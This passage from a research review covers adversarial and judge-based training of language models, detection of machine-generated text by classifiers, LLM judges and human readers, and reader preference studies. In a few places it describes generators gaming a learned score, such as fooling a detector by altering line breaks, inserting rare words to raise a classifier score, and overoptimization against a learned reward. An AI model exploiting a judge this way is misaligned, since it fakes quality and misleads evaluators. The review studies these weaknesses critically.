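Wang and colleagues randomized the presentation order, which makes position bias cancel on average. But if the order varies within a GRPO group, a reply can score higher than the others because of its position, and the update will reinforce whatever that reply contains. Using the same order for the whole group avoids this. Wang and colleagues' judge also scored each reply separately before comparing them, which may have reduced the bias.

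Another option is to train the judge. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used a single language model as both generator and discriminator, which they call the critic. The generator reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic reads the question with this answer and an expert's, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), trains both roles together with reinforcement learning.

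The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0 for choosing the generator's, and an intermediate reward for declaring a tie. Suppose a tie earns 0.55. A critic with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn only 0.50 on average by picking an answer, so it does better to declare a tie. At 60 percent, it does better to pick. The reward for a tie therefore sets the confidence threshold for picking an answer.

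A critic that can't declare a tie has to guess when it can't tell two answers apart. If the generator writes several answers that are all as good as the expert's, some will get a reward of 1 and others 0 by chance, and training will favor the ones that got 1. If the critic can declare ties, all of these answers get the same reward and the update doesn't favor any of them. This matters most late in training, when the generator's answers are close to the expert's.

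Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No old answers in the critic's training | 35.4% |

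They call the tie option crucial, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point drop from removing it could be chance. The theoretical argument for ties is stronger than this evidence. There is better evidence for letting the critic reason and for training it on both old and new answers, a precaution that Ma and colleagues and Damani and colleagues also took.

Showing the critic two answers worked better than showing it one, the opposite of what happened with DeepSeek. This may be because the critic was trained. If the order of the answers varied, a critic that always chose the first would be right only half the time, so training would discourage the habit, while nothing corrects it in a prompted judge.

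RARO's critic learned something about correctness as well as authorship. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 53.6 percent. On poetry, where correctness doesn't apply, GPT-5 was the only judge. It preferred the poems of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO to expert poems in 25 percent of comparisons, compared with 5.9 percent after fine-tuning alone.

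RARO came closer to matching training with a verifier when the critic could easily check an answer. Cai and colleagues also tested it on a puzzle that asks for a way to combine four numbers to make 24. Checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic, and RARO reached 54.4 percent accuracy, compared with 57.7 percent for training with a verifier. On DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem, a model of the same size reached 41.3 percent with RARO and 50.9 percent with a verifier.

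## Which generated text deceives classifiers and which deceives people

A typical classifier relies on statistics, such as how often a text uses rare words. Readers can't measure these statistics as they read, but they notice when a story contradicts itself or has no point. A change that makes generated text more convincing to readers can therefore make it easier for a classifier to identify, as happened when Hashimoto and colleagues lowered the temperature of their headline model.

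### Cutting off unlikely words

A language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including thousands that would make no sense at that point in the text. Each of these is very unlikely, but their combined probability can reach a few percent. If it is 2 percent at every step, a passage of 100 tokens has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one token that doesn't fit, which can be enough to make a reader suspicious.

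Many systems exclude unlikely tokens. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set total, such as 96 percent. Both make the text smoother, but they remove surprising words that a person might have chosen.

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often people use words that language models rank low. They checked how five open models ranked each token in human-written stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles. On average, 18 percent of the tokens were outside the model's top 10 and 8 percent outside its top 50. A 192-token passage by a person would therefore contain about 16 tokens that a generator limited to its top 50 could not have produced at that point. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, a top-10 cutoff excluded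 42 percent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12 percent of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared classifiers and people on text from the same generator, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. For each sampling method, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model that processes a whole passage at once, to distinguish generated passages from web page passages, using about 250,000 of each. They also trained a simpler classifier that used only word counts.

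University students then judged passages from a set of 150 generated and 150 human-written ones, after going through ten examples as a group. They saw the first 16 tokens of a passage, guessed whether a person or a machine had written it, and guessed again as the passage grew to 192 tokens. The table shows their accuracy at 192 tokens, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Sampling method | BERT | Word counts | Students |
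|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 tokens | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus, 96 percent | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| No cutoff | 79% | 59% | 71% |

The top-40 passages were the hardest for students and the easiest for both classifiers. The other two rows fit the explanation less well, because students should have done best on text with no cutoff and did not. But the difference between 71 and 77 percent may be noise, since there were only about 80 judgments of generated text per method.

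Both students and classifiers detected generated text more accurately in longer passages. With nucleus sampling or no cutoff, BERT's accuracy rose from 55 percent on the shortest passages to about 81 percent on the longest. With the top-40 cutoff, it was already above 80 percent at 16 tokens. Those figures are for passages that the model wrote without a prompt. Starting each passage with one word from a human text made the top-40 passages harder to detect, because the first word was no longer always one of the same 40. On short passages, the students' most common mistake was to take generated text for human writing.

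The classifiers' accuracy also depended heavily on the sampling method. One trained on passages generated with top-40 sampling was right 90 percent of the time on similar passages but only 44 percent of the time on passages sampled with no cutoff. A discriminator's scores may therefore mean little if researchers change the generator's sampling settings after training the discriminator.

These results also suggest that training against a classifier could make generated text less convincing to people. If the generator's words are too predictable, it can improve its classifier score by using rarer ones. Using them where they don't fit would still improve the score, but people would be less likely to be fooled.

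### What classifiers detect and what they miss

A classifier can detect generated text with very little information. Garcés Arias and colleagues gave theirs only two numbers per text, one for how predictable its tokens were to a separate language model and one for how varied its word sequences were. The average AUC was about 0.97. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen generated text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier trained only on text from a GPT-2 model still averaged 0.95 on text from newer open models.

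In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) tested two detectors that treat surprising text as more likely to be human but don't measure whether it makes sense. When the sampling was random enough to produce nonsense, one of the detectors ranked nearly all of it as more human than real human writing. The study had no human readers, but few people would have made that mistake.

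Classifiers can also rely on features that have nothing to do with the writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that in some collections of scientific abstracts, the human texts still had the line breaks of the original PDF files, while the generated ones were single blocks. Changing only the line breaks of generated abstracts reversed 20 to 27 percent of a public detector's correct decisions. A generator trained against such a detector could learn to fool it by changing line breaks, which most readers would ignore.

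The best detectors now do much better than this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, compared Pangram, a commercial detector, with large language models given only a prompt. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each identified 97 percent of the fully generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini flagged one. On a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who had written the wording 94 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, from 2024, did so only 55 percent of the time.

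The prompted models may have learned the style of well-known generators from text on the internet. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the developer of 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from eight other developers, the models Desai and colleagues tested were right at most 35 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that some of those developers may have trained their models on the larger companies' output, which would make the texts hard to tell apart.

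### Readers without experience

By 2021, people with no training could no longer identify the output of the best language models. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read five passages of a little over 100 words and rated each on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine-generated. People wrote some of the passages, and either GPT-2 or the much larger GPT-3 generated the rest. The researchers set the temperature to 0.7, which favors likely words much as a cutoff does.

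They then repeated the GPT-3 test with new participants and three kinds of brief training. The most effective gave participants three practice passages with the correct answers and short explanations. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

| Kind of text | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3, after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 57% |
| News | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 56% |
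| All | 58% | 50% | 55% |

The training produced a significant improvement overall but not for any single kind of text. Written instructions and side-by-side comparisons helped less.

The participants' reasons help explain the poor results. In a sample of 150 comments from untrained participants who judged GPT-3's text, 47 percent of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar or tone, and only 25 percent concerned content. Many participants expected a machine to make grammatical mistakes or to be incapable of describing feelings. They also used the same features to support opposite conclusions, and their verdicts agreed no more often than chance. After the three examples, half the reasons concerned content, but accuracy improved only slightly.

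### Readers who use language models often

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found readers who did far better. They took 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had GPT-4o write another 30 with the same titles and similar lengths. Of the first five people they hired to identify the generated articles, four rarely or never used language models for writing and did little better than chance. The fifth edited generated text every day and was almost always right. They then hired four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, and all four did well.

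The table compares the two groups' verdicts on the same 60 articles.

| Readers | Generated articles they called human | Real articles they called human |
|---|---|---|
| Four with little experience | 43% | 48% |
| Five frequent users | 7% | 97% |

Inexperienced readers judged GPT-4o's articles to be human-written almost as often as they did the real ones. Frequent users easily told the two apart, but a study with only inexperienced readers could have concluded that GPT-4o's articles were indistinguishable from professional journalism. The inexperienced readers were also nearly as confident in their judgments, rating their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

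The inexperienced readers treated any unusual word as a sign of machine writing, while the frequent users knew which words language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Across the whole study, the frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53 percent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 percent. They noticed lists of exactly three items and sentences built on "not only ... but also". About a quarter of their explanations mentioned a lack of originality, and 22 percent mentioned quotations, for example that every expert in an article spoke the same way.

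One of the frequent users also noticed that generated articles reuse names, and 63 percent of GPT-4o's articles included someone called Emily or Sarah. People who read enough of a model's output can apparently tell when it uses some expressions too often, which Ippolito and colleagues had assumed people can't do. These readers have in effect trained on the model's output, as a discriminator does.

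Their knowledge didn't always carry over to other models. One frequent user, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, missed 20 percent of the articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and flagged 30 percent of a new set of human articles as generated. Another identified only 17 percent of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, mainly because this reader took their contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. But the five readers looked for different things, so their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 180 articles in the tests of GPT-4o, Claude and o1-pro.

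This study had only nine readers, and the frequent users did work such as editing and copywriting, so their skill with text may have helped as much as their experience with language models. They also knew the patterns in text from popular chat models. Training against a discriminator would give a generator's text new patterns that no reader had had the chance to learn. The frequent users might still notice a contradiction or an empty paragraph, but their lists of suspicious words could be useless.

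### What changes the result of a human test

The share of generated texts that readers identify says little on its own, because many readers assume that a person wrote whatever they are reading. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that readers identified only 43 percent of posts that a language model had altered. This looks worse than guessing, but they called just 22 percent of the human posts AI, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. (They could also answer "don't know".)

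*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites a study by Richter and Larsson in which readers showed no ability to tell generated texts from human ones. They labeled 33 percent of the human texts as AI-generated and, in the worst case, 32 percent of the generated texts.

The next table makes the same comparison for several groups. The results for lecturers come from *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of earlier studies. The results for research introductions come from *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), in which one person judged 120 introductions, with Claude as the generator.

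| Readers | Generated texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richter and Larsson's readers, worst case | 32% | 33% | −1 |
| Four inexperienced readers of articles | 57% | 52% | 5 |
| 63 university lecturers | 57% | 36% | 21 |
| LinkedIn readers | 43% | 22% | 21 |
| One reader of research introductions | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Five frequent users of language models | 93% | 3% | 89 |

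The groups read different texts from different models, so small differences between their results mean little. But the results vary very widely, and knowledge of the subject doesn't explain the variation. The university lecturers did much worse than the frequent users. The review also lists a study in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish generated advice from expert advice.

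A newer or larger generator isn't always harder to detect either. The LinkedIn readers identified 49 percent of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 37 percent of those altered by the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Perhaps Gemma changed the posts less.

The content of a text can also mislead readers. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers recognized 59 percent of generated fake news as machine-written, but only 45 percent of generated news that was accurate. They may have treated dubious claims as a sign of machine writing, although people write false news too. If so, a generator that learned to avoid dubious claims would seem more human to these readers, even if its style were mechanical.

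#### Time and length

Reading time and text length also matter, but neither makes up for inexperience. Clark and colleagues based their payments on about $10 an hour, which allowed a minute and a half per passage, including writing a reason. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, or an estimated $15 to $30 an hour, so their readers spent about four to eight minutes on each. Even with long articles and plenty of time, Russell's inexperienced readers did little better than chance.

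Readers may get worse at detecting generated text after judging many items. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that participants could not distinguish generated news from human-written news, and that their accuracy fell after about 30 items. However, its figures are inconsistent. It counts 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, or about two each, but says that everyone judged at least five items. The fatigue finding is plausible but needs better evidence.

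#### One text or two

Readers, like any other judge, should find it easier to pick the generated text from a pair than to classify a single text. Suppose readers' suspicion follows a bell curve for each source, with the same spread but a higher average for generated text. A reader who is right about 70 percent of single texts would then pick the generated text from a pair 77 percent of the time. Pairs also stop readers from habitually calling everything human, since they have to choose one of the two.

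The forced choice also has a drawback, because judges must call one text human even if both are obviously machine-written. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 251 judges chose which of two opinion pieces a person had written, but the writers of both had used a chatbot. Two obviously machine-written pieces could therefore each have scored 50 percent. Judges chose the pieces by writers whom Tabach had warned about an AI detector in 54 percent of comparisons, although these texts did not differ from the unwarned writers' texts in any feature he measured. The judges may have noticed something that those measurements missed, but there were only 21 writers, so a few unusually good or bad pieces could also have produced the difference.

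#### Knowing the author

People who know an author's writing can judge whether a text sounds like that author, not just whether it sounds human. In the Turing-RL test, participants had read the user's earlier messages, so a casual, friendly reply could seem human but still be wrong for a user who is always curt.

We have better evidence of how much familiarity with a writer helps language models recognize their work than of how much it helps people. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to identify who wrote short stories, without giving it a list of candidates. It named the right writer for 92 percent of the stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, but for under 2 percent of the texts by writers it had rated as unknown. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a game that could test whether familiarity also helps people, in which middle-school students look for chatbots that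 imitate them and their classmates. If it does, a generator that convinces strangers may still fail to fool friends of the person it imitates.

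## Whether text that passes as human is also preferred

A reader who takes a story for human work may still dislike it, because people write plenty of bad stories. Another reader may recognize a chatbot's prose and like it better than the human alternative. When a generated text competes with a human one, there are four possible results:

| | Preferred to the human text | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|
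| **Passes as human** | The generator learned from better writers than the one it competes with | The generator copied ordinary human writing, faults included |
| **Doesn't pass** | The text is polished in a recognizably artificial way | The text is incoherent or repetitive |

In the VARL experiment, training on the discriminator's score alone produced stories that stayed close to human ones in tone and plot but rarely beat them, and fine-tuning produced stories that got stuck in loops.

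Wang and colleagues found something close to the lower left result in simulated chat. Their test judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored how closely each reply engaged with the conversation and fitted the user's earlier behavior. A 397-billion-parameter model with no special training got the highest score, above the users' real replies. Yet Sonnet rated its replies as little more human than those of the 8-billion-parameter model, also without special training. The first score measures relevance, which is only one part of what makes a reader prefer a reply.

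### How far passing limits preference

If the best possible judge can barely tell generated text from reference text, readers must like the two about equally. Suppose the generator and the reference source each compete with the same rival, such as a group of student writers. Each text *y* has a chance *w*(*y*) of beating the rival's text. If the generator produces *y* with probability π(*y*) and the reference source with probability ρ(*y*), their win rates are Σ π(*y*) *w*(*y*) and Σ ρ(*y*) *w*(*y*). Since *w*(*y*) is between 0 and 1, the two win rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance (TV) between π and ρ, which is small when the best judge can barely tell the texts apart.

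For example, if the best judge of single texts is right 55 percent of the time, the total variation distance (TV) between the generator's texts and the reference writers' is 0.1. If the reference writers beat the students 70 percent of the time, the generator must beat the students between 60 and 80 percent of the time. A perfect imitator would beat them exactly 70 percent of the time, but would only tie with the reference writers.

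A real discriminator's accuracy gives no such guarantee.

### Readers' choices before and after fine-tuning

The best evidence for the upper left result comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by the author and a description of what the excerpt should contain. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

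Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own excerpts. The other 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in writing. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

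| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. They divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so if readers choose the AI excerpt 80 percent of the time, the ratio is 4 divided by ¼, or 16. The percentages for the prompted models come from converting these ratios.

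The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model's prose is the least certain of the reversals, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 52 to 63 percent. The general readers showed a clearer preference on average but hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement about the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts was 0.12, compared with 0.67 for the experts.

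The first column averages three models and 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors, so the columns differ in more than fine-tuning. Comparing results for the same author removes part of this problem. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 24 on quality.

These models learned from the authors' own prose but were compared with other people's imitations of it. A perfect imitator of Atwood would be preferred to those imitations as often as Atwood's own prose would, which could be far more than half the time. The result is therefore consistent with the models imitating excellent writing well, and doesn't require them to write better than the authors they learned from.

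### Detectability and preference

Fine-tuning also made the excerpts much harder for software to detect. Pangram, the commercial detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted models' excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned models' excerpts, which is one out of 30, with one excerpt per model. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the prompted models' excerpts and none from the fine-tuned models. Readers did not guess who had written the excerpts, so "passing" here means passing a detector, though the researchers cite a *New Yorker* article in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing.

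Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether detectability predicted preference. When expert readers judged the prompted models' work, raising an excerpt's Pangram score from 0 to 1 cut the odds that they would choose it for style by a factor of 6.3. General readers did not penalize high-scoring excerpts in this way, and neither did experts once the models were fine-tuned.

This is weak evidence that experts dislike whatever the detector picks up, because almost every AI excerpt scored above 0.9 and no human excerpt did, so the score was nearly a label for whether an AI or a human had written the excerpt. If the score were exactly 1 for AI excerpts and 0 for human ones, the experts' slopes would be the logarithms of the odds ratios, which are −1.83 for style and −2.04 for quality. The actual slopes were close to these, at −1.85 and −2.01. The analysis thus largely repeats the finding that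 experts preferred the human excerpts. Showing that detectable traits drove their choices would require AI excerpts that varied widely in detectability.

The mediation analysis was meant to identify those traits by estimating how much of the link between detectability and the experts' choices runs through three measured features of style. For the prompted models, cliché density accounted for 16.4 percent of the link. All three features together accounted for 25.4 percent, which leaves about three quarters unexplained. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3 percent, which was not statistically significant.

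The researchers conclude that fine-tuning removed artificial habits of style rather than hiding them. That is plausible, and both a detector and an expert would probably notice clichés. But the fall to 1.3 percent adds little support, because after fine-tuning no penalty remained to explain.

The study also can't show that making text less detectable makes readers like it more. Training on good books could have improved the prose and lowered the detection scores independently. Changing only a text's line breaks can also fool some detectors, but is unlikely to make readers like the text more. The evidence is even more indirect for discriminator training, because these models learned by ordinary fine-tuning, without a discriminator.

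### Language models' taste for model-written text

Many experiments replace readers with LLM judges, whose preferences can differ from people's. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Żatuchin reanalyzed the published version of the experiment, which used five models both as writers and as judges. Human judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 36 percent of the time, while the five models chose them 77 to 95 percent of the time.

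Żatuchin found little evidence that models favor their own writing. The study compared how often a model chose its own text with the rate predicted from the text's general appeal and the model's general leanings. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the study would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points. The models dated from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern holds for newer ones, testing with a different model from the one used in training offers little protection, because the second model probably has the same preferences.

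Familiarity may be part of the reason. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which LLM judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, which is text a language model can easily predict, whoever wrote it. People often choose words to which models assign low probability. A discriminator trained on human text would therefore learn to treat very predictable wording as a sign of the generator and give a lower score to text that an LLM judge would favor.

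Formatting can cause the same conflict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 30 pairs of texts with equivalent content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. Four of five LLM judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as the human readers did. The sample is small, and the readers often disagreed. A discriminator that compared generated text with ordinary human prose would quickly learn to penalize extra headings and bullet points.

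The VARL story experiment shows this conflict during training. Damani and colleagues told the training judge to consider "imagery, tension, and narrative substance", among other things. About half the stories from the model trained with this judge alone were ominous, compared with about 10 percent of stories by people. An ideal discriminator given only a story's tone would score this model's ominous stories 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and its other stories 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

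Suppose the judge preferred ominous stories to the human story 30 percent of the time and other stories 20 percent of the time. Training on the judge alone would then make ominous stories more common. With VARL's multiplied reward, ominous stories would earn an average of 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.05 and other stories 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.13. Training would therefore make ominous stories less common, even though the judge preferred them more often.

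LLM judges sometimes prefer human-written text. In the final test, GPT-5.5 chose the human story over VARL's in 78 percent of comparisons. The human stories had done well with Reddit voters, the generator was small, and the judge had instructions not to reward a story merely for being "polished, verbose, emotionally intense, or obviously literary". Any of these could have outweighed a general preference for model-written prose.

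### Agreement between judges

Studies disagree about how closely LLM judges match human readers of creative writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared LLM and human scores on stories written by people. It found a rank correlation of 0.01 for how surprising the stories were, and statistically significant but weak correlations for seven other qualities. By contrast, *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings closely matched the average of two human annotators on both human and generated texts, while GPT-4o's matched less closely. Two annotators provide weak support for a general claim, but the result suggests that researchers need to check each judge on the kind of text and the quality they want to measure.

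Many researchers instead check one LLM judge against another. *SAGE* (2026), which used language models to interpret literature, reports agreement above 94 percent between evaluators but leaves open whether this would hold across different model families. Judges can agree this often because they are both accurate or because they make the same errors. Suppose two judges each choose the right text in 80 percent of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of pairs and are right on 94 percent of those. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every pair but are still right on only 80 percent.

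If the two judges' errors were independent, each judge would have to be right about 97 percent of the time for them to agree on 94 percent of pairs. Shared errors are a more likely explanation in a matter of taste. When a second judge confirms a gain, the gain probably doesn't come from a trick that works only on the first judge, but readers may still have different tastes from both judges.

### The trained systems side by side

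The table compares recent systems that learned from a discriminator's score. In most of them, the discriminator also kept learning, so its early and late scores aren't comparable. The table marks these systems as having no fixed scale.

| System | Reference text | Change in discriminator score | LLM judge | People | Do the judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD (Ye and colleagues) | GPT-5-Chat's answers | No fixed scale | 0.5 to 1.6 points above fine-tuning | Usually preferred it to fine-tuning | Yes, on preference |
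| GAD with more widely spread scores (Cui and colleagues) | A teacher model's answers | No fixed scale | 1.8 points above GAD for one student | Same trend | Yes, on preference |
| Persistent negatives (Ma and colleagues) | GPT-5-Chat's answers | No fixed scale | 1.7 to 5.3 points above the original students | Not measured | Unknown |
| VARL, stories (Damani and colleagues) | Popular Reddit stories | No fixed scale | Win rate up from 2% to 22% | Not measured | Unknown |
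| RARO, poems (Cai and colleagues) | Expert poems | No fixed scale | Win rate 25%, against 5.9% for fine-tuning | Not measured | Unknown |
| Turing-RL (Wang and colleagues) | Users' real replies | A different judge did the testing | Rated most human in chat and on Reddit | Chosen as real 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit | Partly, on authorship |
| Frozen teacher (*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*) | The teacher's own answers | Up 4.7 to 12.0 points | Accuracy tested instead | Accuracy tested instead | Doesn't apply |

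People judged the output in only three of these rows. They compared quality for the two versions of GAD, and for Turing-RL they judged who had written the reply. They never did both on the same texts, so none of these experiments can show whether the outputs that passed as human were also the ones readers preferred.

The GAD results suggest that training can make a student's answers more preferred even if they don't pass as the teacher's. When Ma and colleagues trained a student with ordinary GAD, the discriminator still ranked an average of 89 percent of pairs correctly. Yet LLM judges usually preferred GAD students to fine-tuned ones, and so did the people in Ye and colleagues' comparisons. Because these comparisons were between two students, a GAD student could win even if its answers were easy to tell from the teacher's.

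A toy experiment by Ye and colleagues shows one way this could happen. The teacher produced numbers clustered around several peaks, and the student could learn only one peak. Fine-tuning spread the student's output across all the teacher's peaks and the gaps between them, while GAD concentrated it where the teacher's output was common. A judge who sees one answer at a time would probably prefer the GAD student, although neither student reproduces the teacher's range.

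### Why the results differ

Whether readers prefer AI text to human text depends partly on their expertise. In the author-imitation study, experts and general readers compared the same excerpts by prompted models and human writers, and the experts preferred the human writing while the general readers preferred the AI's. Only the readers differed, so the texts can't explain the disagreement. Earlier studies point the same way, but they used different texts from one another, so their results reflect both the readers' expertise and the quality of the writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two studies in which literary experts preferred professional writers to a language model, and one in which ordinary readers preferred a language model to canonical authors such as Shakespeare.

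The quality of the human text matters too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by four language models. All three gave every model a higher average than the students, by 9 to 31 points, though they disagreed about which model was best. Readers could therefore prefer a generated essay to a student's because it doesn't read like a student's, and a discriminator trained on student essays would penalize it for that difference.

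Ye and colleagues' results with GAD allow a rough test of whether better reference text also helps in discriminator training. They trained the same two Llama students on answers from GPT-5-Chat and, separately, from the open Qwen2.5-14B. On the LMSYS prompts, where GPT-4o scored the first teacher 1.7 points higher, both students also did better with that teacher:

| Student | Method | Score with GPT-5-Chat as teacher | Score with Qwen2.5-14B as teacher |
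|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | Fine-tuning | 47.6 | 46.9 |
| Llama, 3 billion | GAD | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Fine-tuning | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | GAD | 50.3 | 49.6 |

The better teacher raised the students' scores by 0.6 or 0.7 points with either method. On the other three sets of prompts, where the teachers' scores were closer, neither teacher was consistently better for the students. The differences are small and all come from one LLM judge, but they suggest that better reference text helps about as much with fine-tuning as with a discriminator.

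Another plausible explanation, with less direct support, is that readers dislike the same features that a discriminator penalizes. If so, removing those features should improve both scores. Clichés may be one such feature for expert readers. But general readers did not penalize detectable text, and LLM judges may reward some of it, so the same change could please experts and lower an LLM judge's score. A clean test would remove one feature at a time, keep the rest of the text unchanged, and measure judgments of authorship and preference separately. The mediation analysis only estimates these effects from texts that differ in many ways at once.

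Readers' preferences might also depend on the amount of optimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training against a learned score first raised the true score and then lowered it, and readers' preferences might follow the same pattern. The human comparisons of discriminator-trained models can't test this, because each used a single finished version of a model. Ye and colleagues also chose their version for its high GPT-4o score and acceptable length, so their results would not show a later decline. The closest evidence comes from story models that learned from the LLM judge without a discriminator. With a weaker KL penalty, their stories won more often when GPT-5.5 judged them but moved further from human ones. No readers compared those stories, so we don't know whether people would have shared GPT-5.5's preference.
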